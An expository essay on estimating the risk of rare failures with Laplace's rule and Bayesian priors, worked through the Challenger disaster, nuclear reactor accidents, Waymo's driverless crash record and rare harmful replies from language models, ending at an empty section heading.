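The physicist Richard Feynman pointed out in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, that a risk of 1 in 100,000 would mean NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Working engineers told him the risk was roughly 1 in 100. *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001) explains that NASA required its risk analysts to treat the opinions of its own experts as data. Those experts put the chance of a booster failure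 at 1 in 100,000 per flight without any formal analysis. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed* that after the accident, NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told Congress that the number NASA had been using as its estimate was a "design objective" based on engineering judgement.

NASA had some reason to distrust calculations. Jones recounts in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that a NASA analysis during the Apollo programme gave the Moon missions less than a 5 per cent chance of success. The head of the agency stopped such work, fearing that the numbers would harm the programme. Apollo then landed six crews on the Moon and lost nobody in space. Paté-Cornell and Dillon attribute the low estimate to analysts using a cautious figure for each subsystem, so that the caution compounded. NASA's managers therefore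 knew that a pessimistic calculation could be badly wrong, but this did not give them evidence for an optimistic guess.

The federal Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Panel put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 1,000. It was studying the Shuttle because two planned flights would carry plutonium-powered spacecraft. Three professional risk analysts had worked from the failure rates of 1,903 earlier solid-rocket launches. Silveira objected that their figures ignored advances in design and the extra safety margins of rockets built to carry people. One of the panel's chairmen replied that "we couldn't stretch the historical data" far enough to match NASA's number. The panel's estimate may already have been much lower than the data supported, since a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean only about two failures in 1,903 launches. Jones describes an earlier study that found a failure rate of about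 1 in 40 for solid-fuel boosters. NASA set that figure aside and assumed a rate of 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000.

Feynman used a longer record, compiled by the range safety officer Louis Ullian. Of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. That total included the first few flights of new rockets, when designers are still finding their mistakes, so Feynman suggested 1 in 50 for mature rockets. He thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Because each Shuttle had two boosters, a failure rate of 1 in 50 per rocket meant about 1 in 25 per Shuttle flight.

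This is almost the same as Laplace's 1/26, but only by coincidence. Laplace's figure depends on how often the Shuttle had flown, and would have been 1/12 after ten safe flights or 1/102 after a hundred. The record of other rockets would have supported an estimate near 1 in 25 before the Shuttle flew, when Laplace's rule would have given 1/2.

### The risk in hindsight

Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used NASA's latest risk model to estimate how dangerous the Shuttle had been at important points in its history. The model drew on 30 years of flights and both fatal accidents, the second of which destroyed Columbia in 2003. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, quotes the newspaper *Florida Today* on the results. The chance of a catastrophe was 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, the last of which was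 Challenger's. By the end of the programme it had fallen to 1 in 90.

If those figures are right, the Shuttle was lucky to last as long as it did. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was

(8/9)⁹ × (9/10)¹⁵ ≈ 0.07,

or about 7 per cent. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, reproduce Hamlin's figure for the first flight as 1 in 12, and using that for the first nine flights gives 9 per cent. A constant risk of 1 in 25 would have given 38 per cent, so the safe flights are some reason to suspect that the retrospective figures are too high. The loss of the 25th flight counts the other way. The whole sequence, 24 safe flights and then a loss, is about twice as probable at a constant 1 in 25 as at the retrospective rates, which is too small a difference to decide between them. It is about 1,500 times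 as probable at 1 in 25 as at 1 in 100,000.

Hamlin also found that the risk hardly changed over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It later fell in steps, mostly after accidents had exposed a fault, and sometimes it rose. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply insulating foam to the fuel tank, more debris hit the orbiter, and the risk rose by about 80 per cent. Laplace's estimate fell from 1/2 to 1/26 over the first 24 flights because an observer had learned more about the vehicle, although it was no safer than before. Feynman found that in its flight reviews NASA had confused learning about the vehicle with making it safer, and had often accepted a known problem because earlier flights had survived it.

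A thorough analysis just before Challenger's last flight could have identified about a fifth of the Shuttle's full risk. Benjamin and colleagues estimated this by removing from Hamlin's model everything that the two accidents had revealed. The remaining risk was 1 in 50, which is 2,000 times higher than the managers' figure. John Shannon, who managed the Shuttle programme in 2011, was therefore only partly right when he said there had been "no way to know at the time" what the real risk was.

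### Pooling similar rockets

The Shuttle's own record was short, and the longer record of other rockets was only partly relevant. Empirical Bayes is a method for combining the two. A statistician chooses a prior that matches how failure rates vary among similar systems, then updates it with the record of the system in question. With a beta prior, the average failure rate among the similar systems determines the ratio of a to b, and both parameters are larger when those systems' rates are closer together.

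Suppose mature boosters fail once in 50 uses on average. A prior with a narrow spread of failure rates might have a = 5 and b = 245, and one with a wide spread might have a = 0.5 and b = 24.5. The 24 safe flights used 48 boosters without a failure, so the formula (s + a)/(n + a + b) gives the next booster a 1 in 60 chance of failing under the narrow prior and 1 in 146 under the wide one. The chance that at least one of a flight's two boosters fails is then about 1 in 30 or 1 in 73. After Challenger, with one failure in 50 boosters, both priors give 1 in 50 per booster, because the Shuttle's rate then equals the average.

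Two statisticians applied methods of this kind to the flight that launched the Galileo probe, with its plutonium power supply, in October 1989. They pooled failure data from five military solid-rocket programmes with the Shuttle's record before and after Challenger. They estimated the chance of a catastrophic booster failure at 1 in 60, with a 90 per cent probability that it lay between 1 in 578 and 1 in 21. Variants of the method gave similar central estimates but very different intervals, probably because five programmes are too few to show how widely failure rates vary. Their data also included the Challenger failure, so the estimate does not prove that pooling would have given the right answer in 1985.

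The more similar another rocket was to the Shuttle, the more useful its record was for estimating the Shuttle's risk. Morton Thiokol, the company that built the Shuttle's boosters, had based them mainly on the Air Force's Titan III, one of the most reliable solid rockets ever made. *An Accident Rooted in History*, a chapter of the Rogers Commission's report on Challenger, lists the differences between the two designs. In a Titan joint, tightly fitting insulation kept most of the hot gas away from the O-ring, a rubber sealing ring. The Shuttle's joint had only putty in front of its O-rings, and it bent more easily under pressure. The National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* recommends starting from the long-run failure rate of solid rockets and then asking how the new design differs. The Shuttle joint's second O-ring, which served as a backup, suggested a lower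 risk than the Titan's, but the arrangement of its insulation suggested a higher one.

The Shuttle was also a new vehicle. Cross and Vesely note in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that new launch vehicles have failed far more often on early flights than risk models predicted. The models typically describe a mature vehicle, after engineers have found and fixed its first faults. Benjamin and colleagues cite 390 failures in 4,378 launches worldwide between 1957 and 1999, or 1 in 11, and find that a new vehicle's risk typically halves after about 40 flights. The failure rate of mature rockets therefore probably understated the risk of the Shuttle on its 25th flight.

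### What engineers knew about the O-rings

NASA's managers defended their low risk estimate by citing the quality of the design, but the most detailed knowledge of the booster joints suggested a higher risk.

In 1977 engineers tested a booster case by filling it with water at high pressure. Thiokol's analysis had predicted that the joint would tighten, but it opened by as much as 0.052 inches. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable", and a January 1978 memo warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". After the second flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring, which neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected the gas to reach. In December 1982 Marshall formally accepted that the second O-ring was not a dependable backup.

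The National Academies' appendix shows how analysts could have used this evidence to estimate a probability before the launch. Its example covers the six joints called field joints, at the forecast temperature of 31°F (about −1°C).

1. O-rings eroded more often in cold weather. A curve fitted to 23 earlier flights puts the chance that the first O-ring in a given joint erodes at 95 per cent.
2. Gas had blown past 7 of the 24 first O-rings that had eroded, which gives 29 per cent.
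3. In two of those seven cases the second O-ring also suffered erosion or heat damage, which again gives 29 per cent.
4. Nobody had seen a second O-ring fail in flight, so the appendix leaves the last step as an unknown. In July 1985 a Thiokol engineer had said that it would be a "jump ball" whether a field joint held in such a case. Taking this to mean an even chance gives 50 per cent.

Multiplying the four figures gives about 4 per cent per joint, or 22 per cent for at least one failure among six joints if they fail independently. The first step is uncertain because no earlier launch had been colder than 53°F. Varying that step across the appendix's 90 per cent interval gives final answers from 12 to 23 per cent. At 60°F the same steps give about 3 per cent. People choosing these steps today know how the accident happened, which makes it easier to pick out the right evidence. Still, Thiokol's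 engineers had warned NASA about the cold the night before the launch, so anyone who took the warning seriously had reason to doubt that this flight was exchangeable with the 24 before it.

Like an astronomer's knowledge of the Earth's rotation, the engineers' knowledge of the O-rings came from tests that could have turned out differently, and it told them what to expect when conditions changed. The managers were confident because they assumed that the joint worked as designed, which the 1977 test had already contradicted. They even found the erosion reassuring. On one earlier flight it had gone only a third as deep as the cut needed to make a ring fail in an experiment, and officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge has no safety factor, because the designers meant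 the beam not to crack.

When there have been no disasters, less serious problems are the best check on a claim that disasters are extremely rare. Feynman argued that if the real risk was substantial, a reasonable number of flights would reveal it through faults and near failures, and the Shuttle's flights had done so. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite a Bayesian analysis by Kaplan, which found that the near-misses before Challenger could have indicated a much higher risk than NASA claimed.

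### Allowing for a flawed argument

A person with no access to the O-ring data could still have corrected NASA's figure. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the chance of a disaster only on the assumption that its argument is sound. A disaster can happen whether or not the argument is sound, so the correction has the same form as the sum for a record that may no longer apply. With X for the disaster and A for the soundness of the argument, it is

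P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that NASA's argument fails, and that the risk is then 1 in 25, as for other rockets. The total is

(1/100,000 × 0.99) + (1/25 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00041,

or about 1 in 2,400. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. Even if NASA had claimed that a disaster was impossible, the answer would have been 1 in 2,500.

The estimate depends somewhat on whether the 1 per cent doubt dates from before or after the safe flights. If it dates from before the first flight, the 24 successes reduce the doubt to about 0.4 per cent and the estimate to 1 in 6,200. The loss of Challenger then raises the doubt to 94 per cent. A doubt of 1 per cent was very small for a figure with no analysis behind it. A doubt of 25 per cent would give the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100.

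Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often careful arguments go wrong. One statistical model suggests that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 per cent of drug administrations. These rates are only loosely related to the reliability of an engineering argument, but they make a one-in-a-million chance of error look implausible. Errors can lie in the theory, in the model built from it or in the calculations. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The error in Thiokol's analysis of the booster joint was also in the model.

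A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower, but as with a change of conditions, an estimate close to zero has far more room to rise than to fall. To the complaint that every argument might be flawed, Ord and colleagues answer that independent arguments reduce the doubt. Two independent arguments that each have a 1 per cent chance of failing will both fail only once in 10,000 times. (NASA's successive flight reviews gave little protection of this kind, because they often relied on the same earlier flights.)

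Some flaws are harmless, so the 1 per cent has to be the chance of a flaw serious enough to make the argument worthless. It is harder to choose the risk that applies if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues applied their method to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth, and admitted that they had very little basis for choosing this second number. For the Shuttle, it could be taken from the record of other rockets. A suitable reference class is therefore useful even to someone who mostly trusts the mechanistic argument.

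### Reactor accidents

Unlike NASA's managers, who had hardly calculated anything, the nuclear industry has produced detailed risk calculations for decades. Its analysts use probabilistic risk assessment, in which they identify the combinations of component failures that could cause an accident and estimate the probability of each. The estimates can be extremely low because an accident requires several safety systems to fail at once. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, illustrates the weakness of this reasoning with the Fukushima plant in Japan, where the 2011 tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators. If each generator had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a year, independently of the others, 12 would fail together about once in 100 billion years.

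Raju compared the manufacturers' predictions with the accident record. By the end of 2012 the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years, and eight had suffered core damage, counting the three at Fukushima separately, or one accident per 1,906 reactor-years. The French company Areva had predicted one per 1.4 million for its new design, the EPR. The American company Westinghouse had predicted one per 2 million for its new design, and Indian officials quoted one per 10 million for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam.

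Raju began with a prior spread evenly over accident rates, the continuous-time counterpart of Laplace's. After n accidents in T reactor-years, the probability density of a rate λ is proportional to λⁿ exp(−λT), and the mean rate is (n + 1)/T. With eight accidents in 15,247 reactor-years, the mean is 9/15,247, so the prior adds one imaginary accident and barely affects the result. The probability that the true rate is as low as Areva's figure is then about 5 in 10²⁴, or 3 in 10¹⁸ if Fukushima counts as one accident. Raju warns against taking such numbers literally, and the argument of Ord and colleagues applies to them too, because the chance that Raju's own model is unsuitable is far greater than 5 in 10²⁴.

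The most serious doubt is about pooling old reactors with new ones. Raju's eight accidents happened in older reactors, while Areva's prediction was for a new one. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that the rate of nuclear incidents and accidents has fallen since the 1970s. Rose and Sweeting (2016), who estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years, found little or no sign of learning from past accidents, depending on which list of accidents they used. Raju allowed for learning by letting the accident rate fall exponentially as the industry gained experience, which raised the probability for Areva's figure only to 3 in 10¹⁶. But Raju also assumed that safety had improved by at most a factor of 50. Areva's figure is about 740 times lower than the observed rate, so this assumption largely rules it out in advance. Raju has good evidence that past reactors were far less safe than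 the new designs are supposed to be, but the old accidents cannot settle whether the new designs are that safe, which depends on the engineering.

Indian officials called their safety record "impeccable" after several hundred reactor-years without a major accident. Raju calculated that, with a uniform prior, 394 such reactor-years justify only 33 per cent confidence that the accident rate is below 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year. India's record alone gives an average estimate of one accident in 394 reactor-years, while the pooled world record gives about one in 1,700. Pooling therefore makes Indian reactors look safer than their own record does, but still far more dangerous than officials claimed.

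Counts of nuclear accidents also vary. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) notes that no authoritative public list exists, and *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core-damage events, depending on how one treats Fukushima. Such choices change the observed rate by a factor of two or three, which is small compared with a discrepancy of a factor of several hundred.

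Reactors of its own generation are a fairer test of a risk assessment. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study, the first detailed assessment of this kind, predicted one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years for American reactors. Benjamin and colleagues count three core-melt accidents worldwide in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one in 5,000, and conclude that the real risk at the time of the study was 4 to 10 times its prediction. The comparison is rough, because only one of the three accidents was American. Even so, the error is similar to the factor of five by which they estimate a careful analysis would have understated the Shuttle's risk in 1986, and much smaller than that of NASA's managers, who were wrong by a factor of thousands.

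## Deaths and injuries caused by self-driving cars

Road accidents have the best exposure record of any harm from AI, because companies can count the miles their cars drive. Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to Waymo's published safety data.

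Miles driven are a good choice of trial for estimating crash risk. A car can crash on any mile but almost never crashes twice on the same one, and a count of miles reflects growth in the fleet, which a count of years would not. Official statistics also include human crashes per mile, which can serve as a reference class. Because the record covers so many miles, counting in kilometres would give practically the same estimates.

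### RAND's mileage calculation

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. They used the 2013 death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles, as their standard.

1. If the chance of a death on any one mile is F, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ.
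2. Suppose that the cars are only as safe as human drivers, so that F is 1.09 in 100 million. Find the n at which a run without a death would have only a 5 per cent chance, by setting (1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05.
3. The answer is n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − F), or about 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. For injuries, which are about 70 times as common, the same formula gives about 4 million miles. Measuring a death rate to within 20 per cent requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

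RAND's method uses no prior, but a uniform prior gives almost exactly the same answer. With a uniform prior, after n miles without a death, the probability that the death rate per mile is below F is 1 − (1 − F)ⁿ⁺¹, which is RAND's formula with one extra mile. RAND's "95 per cent confidence" means only that a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of such a good record. Reading it as a 95 per cent probability that the cars are safer in effect assumes Laplace's prior.

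Waymo's 271.3 million miles would give 94.8 per cent confidence if there had been no deaths. The fleet was covering about 4 million miles a week, so it presumably passed the threshold of 275 million in July 2026, but it did so while carrying passengers rather than in tests before release. The threshold depends on the year chosen for comparison. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a human rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022, and at that rate 224 million miles would be enough.

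### Waymo's injuries and deaths

Waymo's cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 the company estimates human drivers would have had in the same areas. The newest peer-reviewed comparison is by Waymo's own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles. It found 79 per cent fewer injury crashes, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

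The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, has since made an independent comparison (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). It examined the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64 in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to the end of 2024. Waymo had 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes.

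The company and the institute report similar ratios of Waymo to human injury crashes, but different rates. Teoh and colleagues put injury crashes at 1.49 per million miles for human drivers and 0.28 for Waymo, both about two-fifths of the company's figures. Waymo counts every alleged injury, adds an allowance for injuries that human drivers never report, and gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. About half of the crashed Waymos in the institute's sample were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. This probably explains only a small part of the reduction, because crashes in which an airbag went off also fell, by 82 per cent, and airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.

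Waymo publishes no separate figure for deaths, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. At least two fatal crashes involved its driverless cars before July 2026. In January 2025 a speeding Tesla hit a stopped, empty Waymo in San Francisco, according to Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker*. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was turning right, and another car then ran over the rider. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025) took its account of the collision from a Waymo spokesperson. Neither Waymo seems to have caused the death in its crash.

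An analyst can therefore count either no deaths caused by the cars or two fatal crashes involving them, and each count needs its own human benchmark. RAND's rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles counts each death once, so it suits the count of deaths. For fatal crashes, Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers were involved in 4,895 in about 222 billion miles on comparable roads, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six. The chance of two or fewer would be about 6 per cent, so Waymo is probably safer than human drivers by this measure too, but the evidence just misses the usual 5 per cent standard. If there had been three fatal crashes, the chance of that many or fewer would be 15 per cent.

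### How far the choice of prior matters

A prior centred on the human rate sets a/(a + b) equal to that rate. The size of a reflects how confident the analyst is that self-driving cars resemble human drivers. Setting a to 1 gives a weak prior, equivalent to having observed one death in about 92 million miles. Setting it to 10 gives a strong prior, equivalent to ten deaths in about 920 million miles.

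The choice of prior hardly affects the estimated injury rate. Waymo's figures imply about 183 injury crashes. The uniform prior and the Jeffreys prior both give 0.68 injury crashes per million miles, and the strong human-centred prior gives 0.70. The estimates for deaths differ much more.

| Prior | Deaths caused per 100 million miles (none known) | Fatal crashes involved in per 100 million miles (two known) |
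|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.37 | 1.11 |
| Jeffreys | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| Human rate, weak | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Human rate, strong | 0.84 | 1.66 |
| *Human drivers* | *1.09* | *2.2* |

The highest estimate of deaths caused is 4.6 times the lowest. With two events on record, the ratio falls to 1.8. All the estimates are below the human rates, but for the strong prior this is mostly because it started at the human rate and the record could only lower it. The uniform prior gives a higher estimate than the weak human-centred prior because it adds the same imaginary death without the 92 million imaginary miles.

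Less severe crashes might help in estimating the risk of death, as near failures could have for the Shuttle. Waymo's figures imply three crashes with a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have had 58. If deaths fell in the same proportion, the cars would be about 20 times as safe as human drivers. But the two fatal crashes are probably among those three, whereas only about one in ten such crashes is fatal when people drive. Three crashes are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason not to assume that deaths have fallen as much as injuries.

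### Are the miles exchangeable?

All these estimates depend on future miles being like past ones. Waymo pools the miles from every version of its software because dividing them would leave too few for a comparison. Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million miles to the end of March, so its cars drove about 50 million in the following three months. If only those 50 million miles counted as evidence about the current software, the confidence level in RAND's calculation would fall from 95 to about 42 per cent, and the uniform prior would give 2 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly twice the human rate. That estimate is too pessimistic, since engineers release new software to improve on the old, and most of the old software carries over. But an update can make a car worse, and the change would show up only slowly in the pooled record. The cars change too, and in October 2026 Waymo announced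 that a new version of its Ojai vehicle would soon join the fleet.

Waymo's reduction in injury crashes also varies by city, from 65 per cent in Los Angeles to 90 per cent in San Francisco, mainly because human drivers do much worse in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's overall crash rate in Austin was 3 per cent higher than the human rate, but they had only two Waymo crashes there. They warn that their results may not apply to cities where Waymo does not yet operate.

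The comparison leaves out some driving conditions. None of the cities in Waymo's data gets much snow. Waymo excludes motorways because it has driven few miles on them, and Teoh and colleagues excluded them because driverless Waymos did not use them during the study. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in their sample happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. This suggests, but does not prove, that Waymos do a larger share of their driving on slow streets than humans do. If so, driving more on faster roads could raise Waymo's death rate much more than its injury rate.

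An Uber test car with a safety driver on board killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, and in 2023 a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Both programmes later shut down. Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage in enough detail for a comparison, so nobody can calculate a rate of deaths and injuries for self-driving cars in general. Pooling the available data would mean judging other companies by the record of one whose programme is still running.

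### Faults shared by a whole fleet

The cars in a self-driving fleet run the same software and can all make the same mistake, whereas human drivers mostly make their own. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). A recall can correct a fault across the fleet, which nobody can do for human drivers, but some of Waymo's problems have persisted after a software fix (Hawkins, 2026, *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles*).

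Shared faults mean that miles are not independent, so a long record contains less information than its length suggests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) accounts for this by using two unknown failure rates instead of one: the chance that any given run fails, and the chance that a run fails when the previous run has failed.

Miles may be the wrong trials to count when estimating the risk of the rarest and worst faults. Suppose that a company updates its software ten times a year and drives 200 million miles a year, and that each update has a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing a fault that kills 50 people before anyone can stop the cars. These faults would cause an average of half a death a year, or 0.25 per 100 million miles. That is two-thirds of the uniform prior's estimate for all deaths caused by Waymo. Yet the company would have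 a 97 per cent chance of driving for three years, or 600 million miles, without such a disaster. If it did, and we counted updates as trials, it would have 30 safe updates, and Laplace's rule would put the risk of a disaster from the next one at 1 in 32. That is far too high if the true risk is 1 in 1,000, but 600 million miles without a disaster are too few to establish that the risk is that low.

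### The limits of testing very reliable software

In the 1990s, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two software reliability researchers in London, pointed out that some systems need to be so reliable that no feasible amount of failure-free testing could, on its own, give enough confidence in them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), which Strigini co-wrote, summarises this limit.

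By Laplace's rule, a company that wants to be 99 per cent sure of driving some future distance without a death must first drive 99 times that distance without one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a successful self-driving car might have a fatal accident once in 10 billion miles, about a hundred times less often than human drivers. By RAND's formula, demonstrating that rate would take 30 billion miles without a death, or about 150 years of driving at Waymo's pace in mid-2026. A larger fleet would cover that distance sooner, but its software would change many times along the way.

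So confidence in extreme reliability has to come partly from knowledge of the design. Such knowledge is harder to get for self-driving cars, because they depend on machine learning to recognise their surroundings, and most established methods for checking conventional software against a specification do not work for machine learning.

### Assuming the worst about the rest of the prior

Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which draws on an assessor's knowledge of a car's design without requiring a full prior. Nobody can justify every part of a full prior, and when a record contains no failures, the unjustified parts can determine the answer. The assessor instead makes a few modest statements. One is a probability, θ, that the car has met an engineering goal, meaning that its death rate is no higher than some low figure ε. Another is a lower limit on any car's death rate,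 because tyres and engines sometimes fail even when the software is perfect.

Infinitely many priors fit these statements. The method finds the one that least supports the claim being tested, such as the claim that the car is safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues prove that this worst prior puts probability θ on a single rate that meets the goal and the rest on a single rate that misses it.

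If nobody has died, the first rate is exactly ε, the worst that still meets the goal. The second is just above p, the limit that the assessor wants to rule out, because a car that barely fails the standard is the hardest to expose by driving it. After n miles without a death, the assessor can then be at least this confident that the rate is no higher than p:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

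For example, let p be the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and let the goal be one hundredth of that rate. The table shows how the result depends on θ.

| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence | Confidence after 271.3 million miles without a death |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 67% |
| 50% | 273 million | 94.9% |
| 90% | 69 million | 99.4% |

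An assessor who is evenly divided needs almost the same mileage as RAND's figure. One with good evidence for the design needs a quarter of that, and a sceptic needs much more. RAND's figure is therefore too high for some cars and too low for others.

Zhao and colleagues also warn that which assumptions are conservative depends on the question. To estimate the chance of a death on the next mile, the assessor should set the second rate at whatever value makes that chance highest, rather than just above p. For the evenly divided assessor, the worst case after 271.3 million miles is about 0.11 deaths per 100 million miles. The uniform prior gives a rate more than three times as high, so it is more pessimistic than giving the design even odds and assuming the worst about everything else.

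The result then depends entirely on θ. Zhao and colleagues would base it on how often similar systems backed by similar evidence turned out to be safe, and on simulations and tests of simple backup systems that can stop the car. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post by one of the method's developers, defends starting from such evidence by arguing that "nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions".

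Some evidence of this kind exists for Waymo. Kalra and Paddock note that alcohol is a factor in 41 per cent of fatal crashes and distraction in 10 per cent, and neither affects software. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. The first result supports a very low rate of deaths caused by the car. The second counts against a hundredfold reduction in fatal crashes of all kinds, since the software failed to avoid nearly one in five of the crashes that another driver started. Both results come from the company's own simulations, and the method has no protection against a θ that is too high, such as the figure close to 1 that NASA's managers would have entered.

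### A forecast from 2016

The uniform prior would have failed badly as a forecast in 2016, when Kalra and Paddock were writing. Google's cars had then driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode without a death. Laplace's rule would have put the risk at 1 in 1.3 million per mile and predicted about 209 deaths over another 271.3 million miles. The weak human-centred prior would have predicted three. Waymo's driverless cars are not known to have caused any. It was already clear in 2016 that a death every 1.3 million miles was implausible, because human drivers travel about 70 times as far per death. The early miles also weren't exchangeable with the later ones, because trained operators sat behind the wheel, ready to take over.

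The same problem arises for any new company. After a million miles without a death, the uniform prior implies that its cars are 92 times as deadly as human drivers, and a regulator who relied on it would not allow them on the road until they had driven another 91 million miles without a death. Under the weak human-centred prior, the company's cars would count as safe as human drivers from the first mile, before anyone had examined them. Uber's fatal crash is a reason not to assume this. The regulator can use either prior for injuries, because a few million miles of driving will correct the estimate. That correction takes too long for deaths, so the regulator has to examine the design and decide how much confidence it deserves.

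## Rare harmful behaviour in language models

Trials are much easier to run on a language model, a program that writes text in reply to a prompt, than on a car. A developer can test a model on thousands of prompts in an afternoon. But a popular model answers millions of prompts a day, so a failure too rare to show up in a test can still happen daily.

### A thousand prompts without a failure

Suppose a developer draws 1,000 prompts at random from those users will send, and the model gives no harmful reply to any of them. These conditions are close to ideal for Laplace's rule, because random drawing makes the trials exchangeable, as it did for the balls in the urn, and only the uniform prior remains in doubt. The table gives the resulting estimates and what they imply for a model with a million uses a day.

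| Estimate after 1,000 prompts without a failure | Failure rate | Failures per day |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior, mean | 1 in 1,002 | 998 |
| Jeffreys prior, mean | 1 in 2,002 | 500 |
| Uniform prior, 95% upper limit | 1 in 335 (0.3%) | 2,990 |
| Jeffreys prior, 95% upper limit | 1 in 521 (0.19%) | 1,920 |

The uniform prior's upper limit is almost exactly 3 in 1,000, which matches a shortcut that medical researchers call the rule of three. If none of n patients has had a certain side effect, its true rate is probably below 3/n. The 3 comes from RAND's formula for cars, (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives np ≈ −ln 0.05, or about 3, when p is small. A drug that has harmed none of 300 patients could therefore still harm 1 in 100.

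The developer would need three million prompts without a failure to be 95 per cent sure that the model fails less than once in a million uses. That is feasible if another program grades the replies, so the limits of testing very reliable software are less of an obstacle for language models than for cars. They are still an obstacle for harms that would be unacceptable even once in many billions of uses.

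The choice of prior most affects the estimated chance of seeing any failure. After the 1,000 prompts, the uniform prior gives a 99.9 per cent chance of at least one failure on the first day of use, and the Jeffreys prior gives 97 per cent. Haldane's prior, which puts half its weight on a failure rate of exactly zero, gives 0.1 per cent. How language models work counts against Haldane's prior. At each step, a model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Unless the developer rules out the least likely tokens, no reply has a probability of exactly zero, although many are too unlikely to matter.

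An informative prior could also give a much lower estimate. If a developer's earlier models failed about once in 100,000 prompts, a beta prior with a = 1 and b = 99,999 would be reasonable for a similar new model. After the 1,000 prompts, the estimated failure rate is 1 in 101,000, or about ten failures a day. The test barely changes the estimate, so the estimate's accuracy depends almost entirely on whether the new model resembles the old ones.

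### Error bars for small tests

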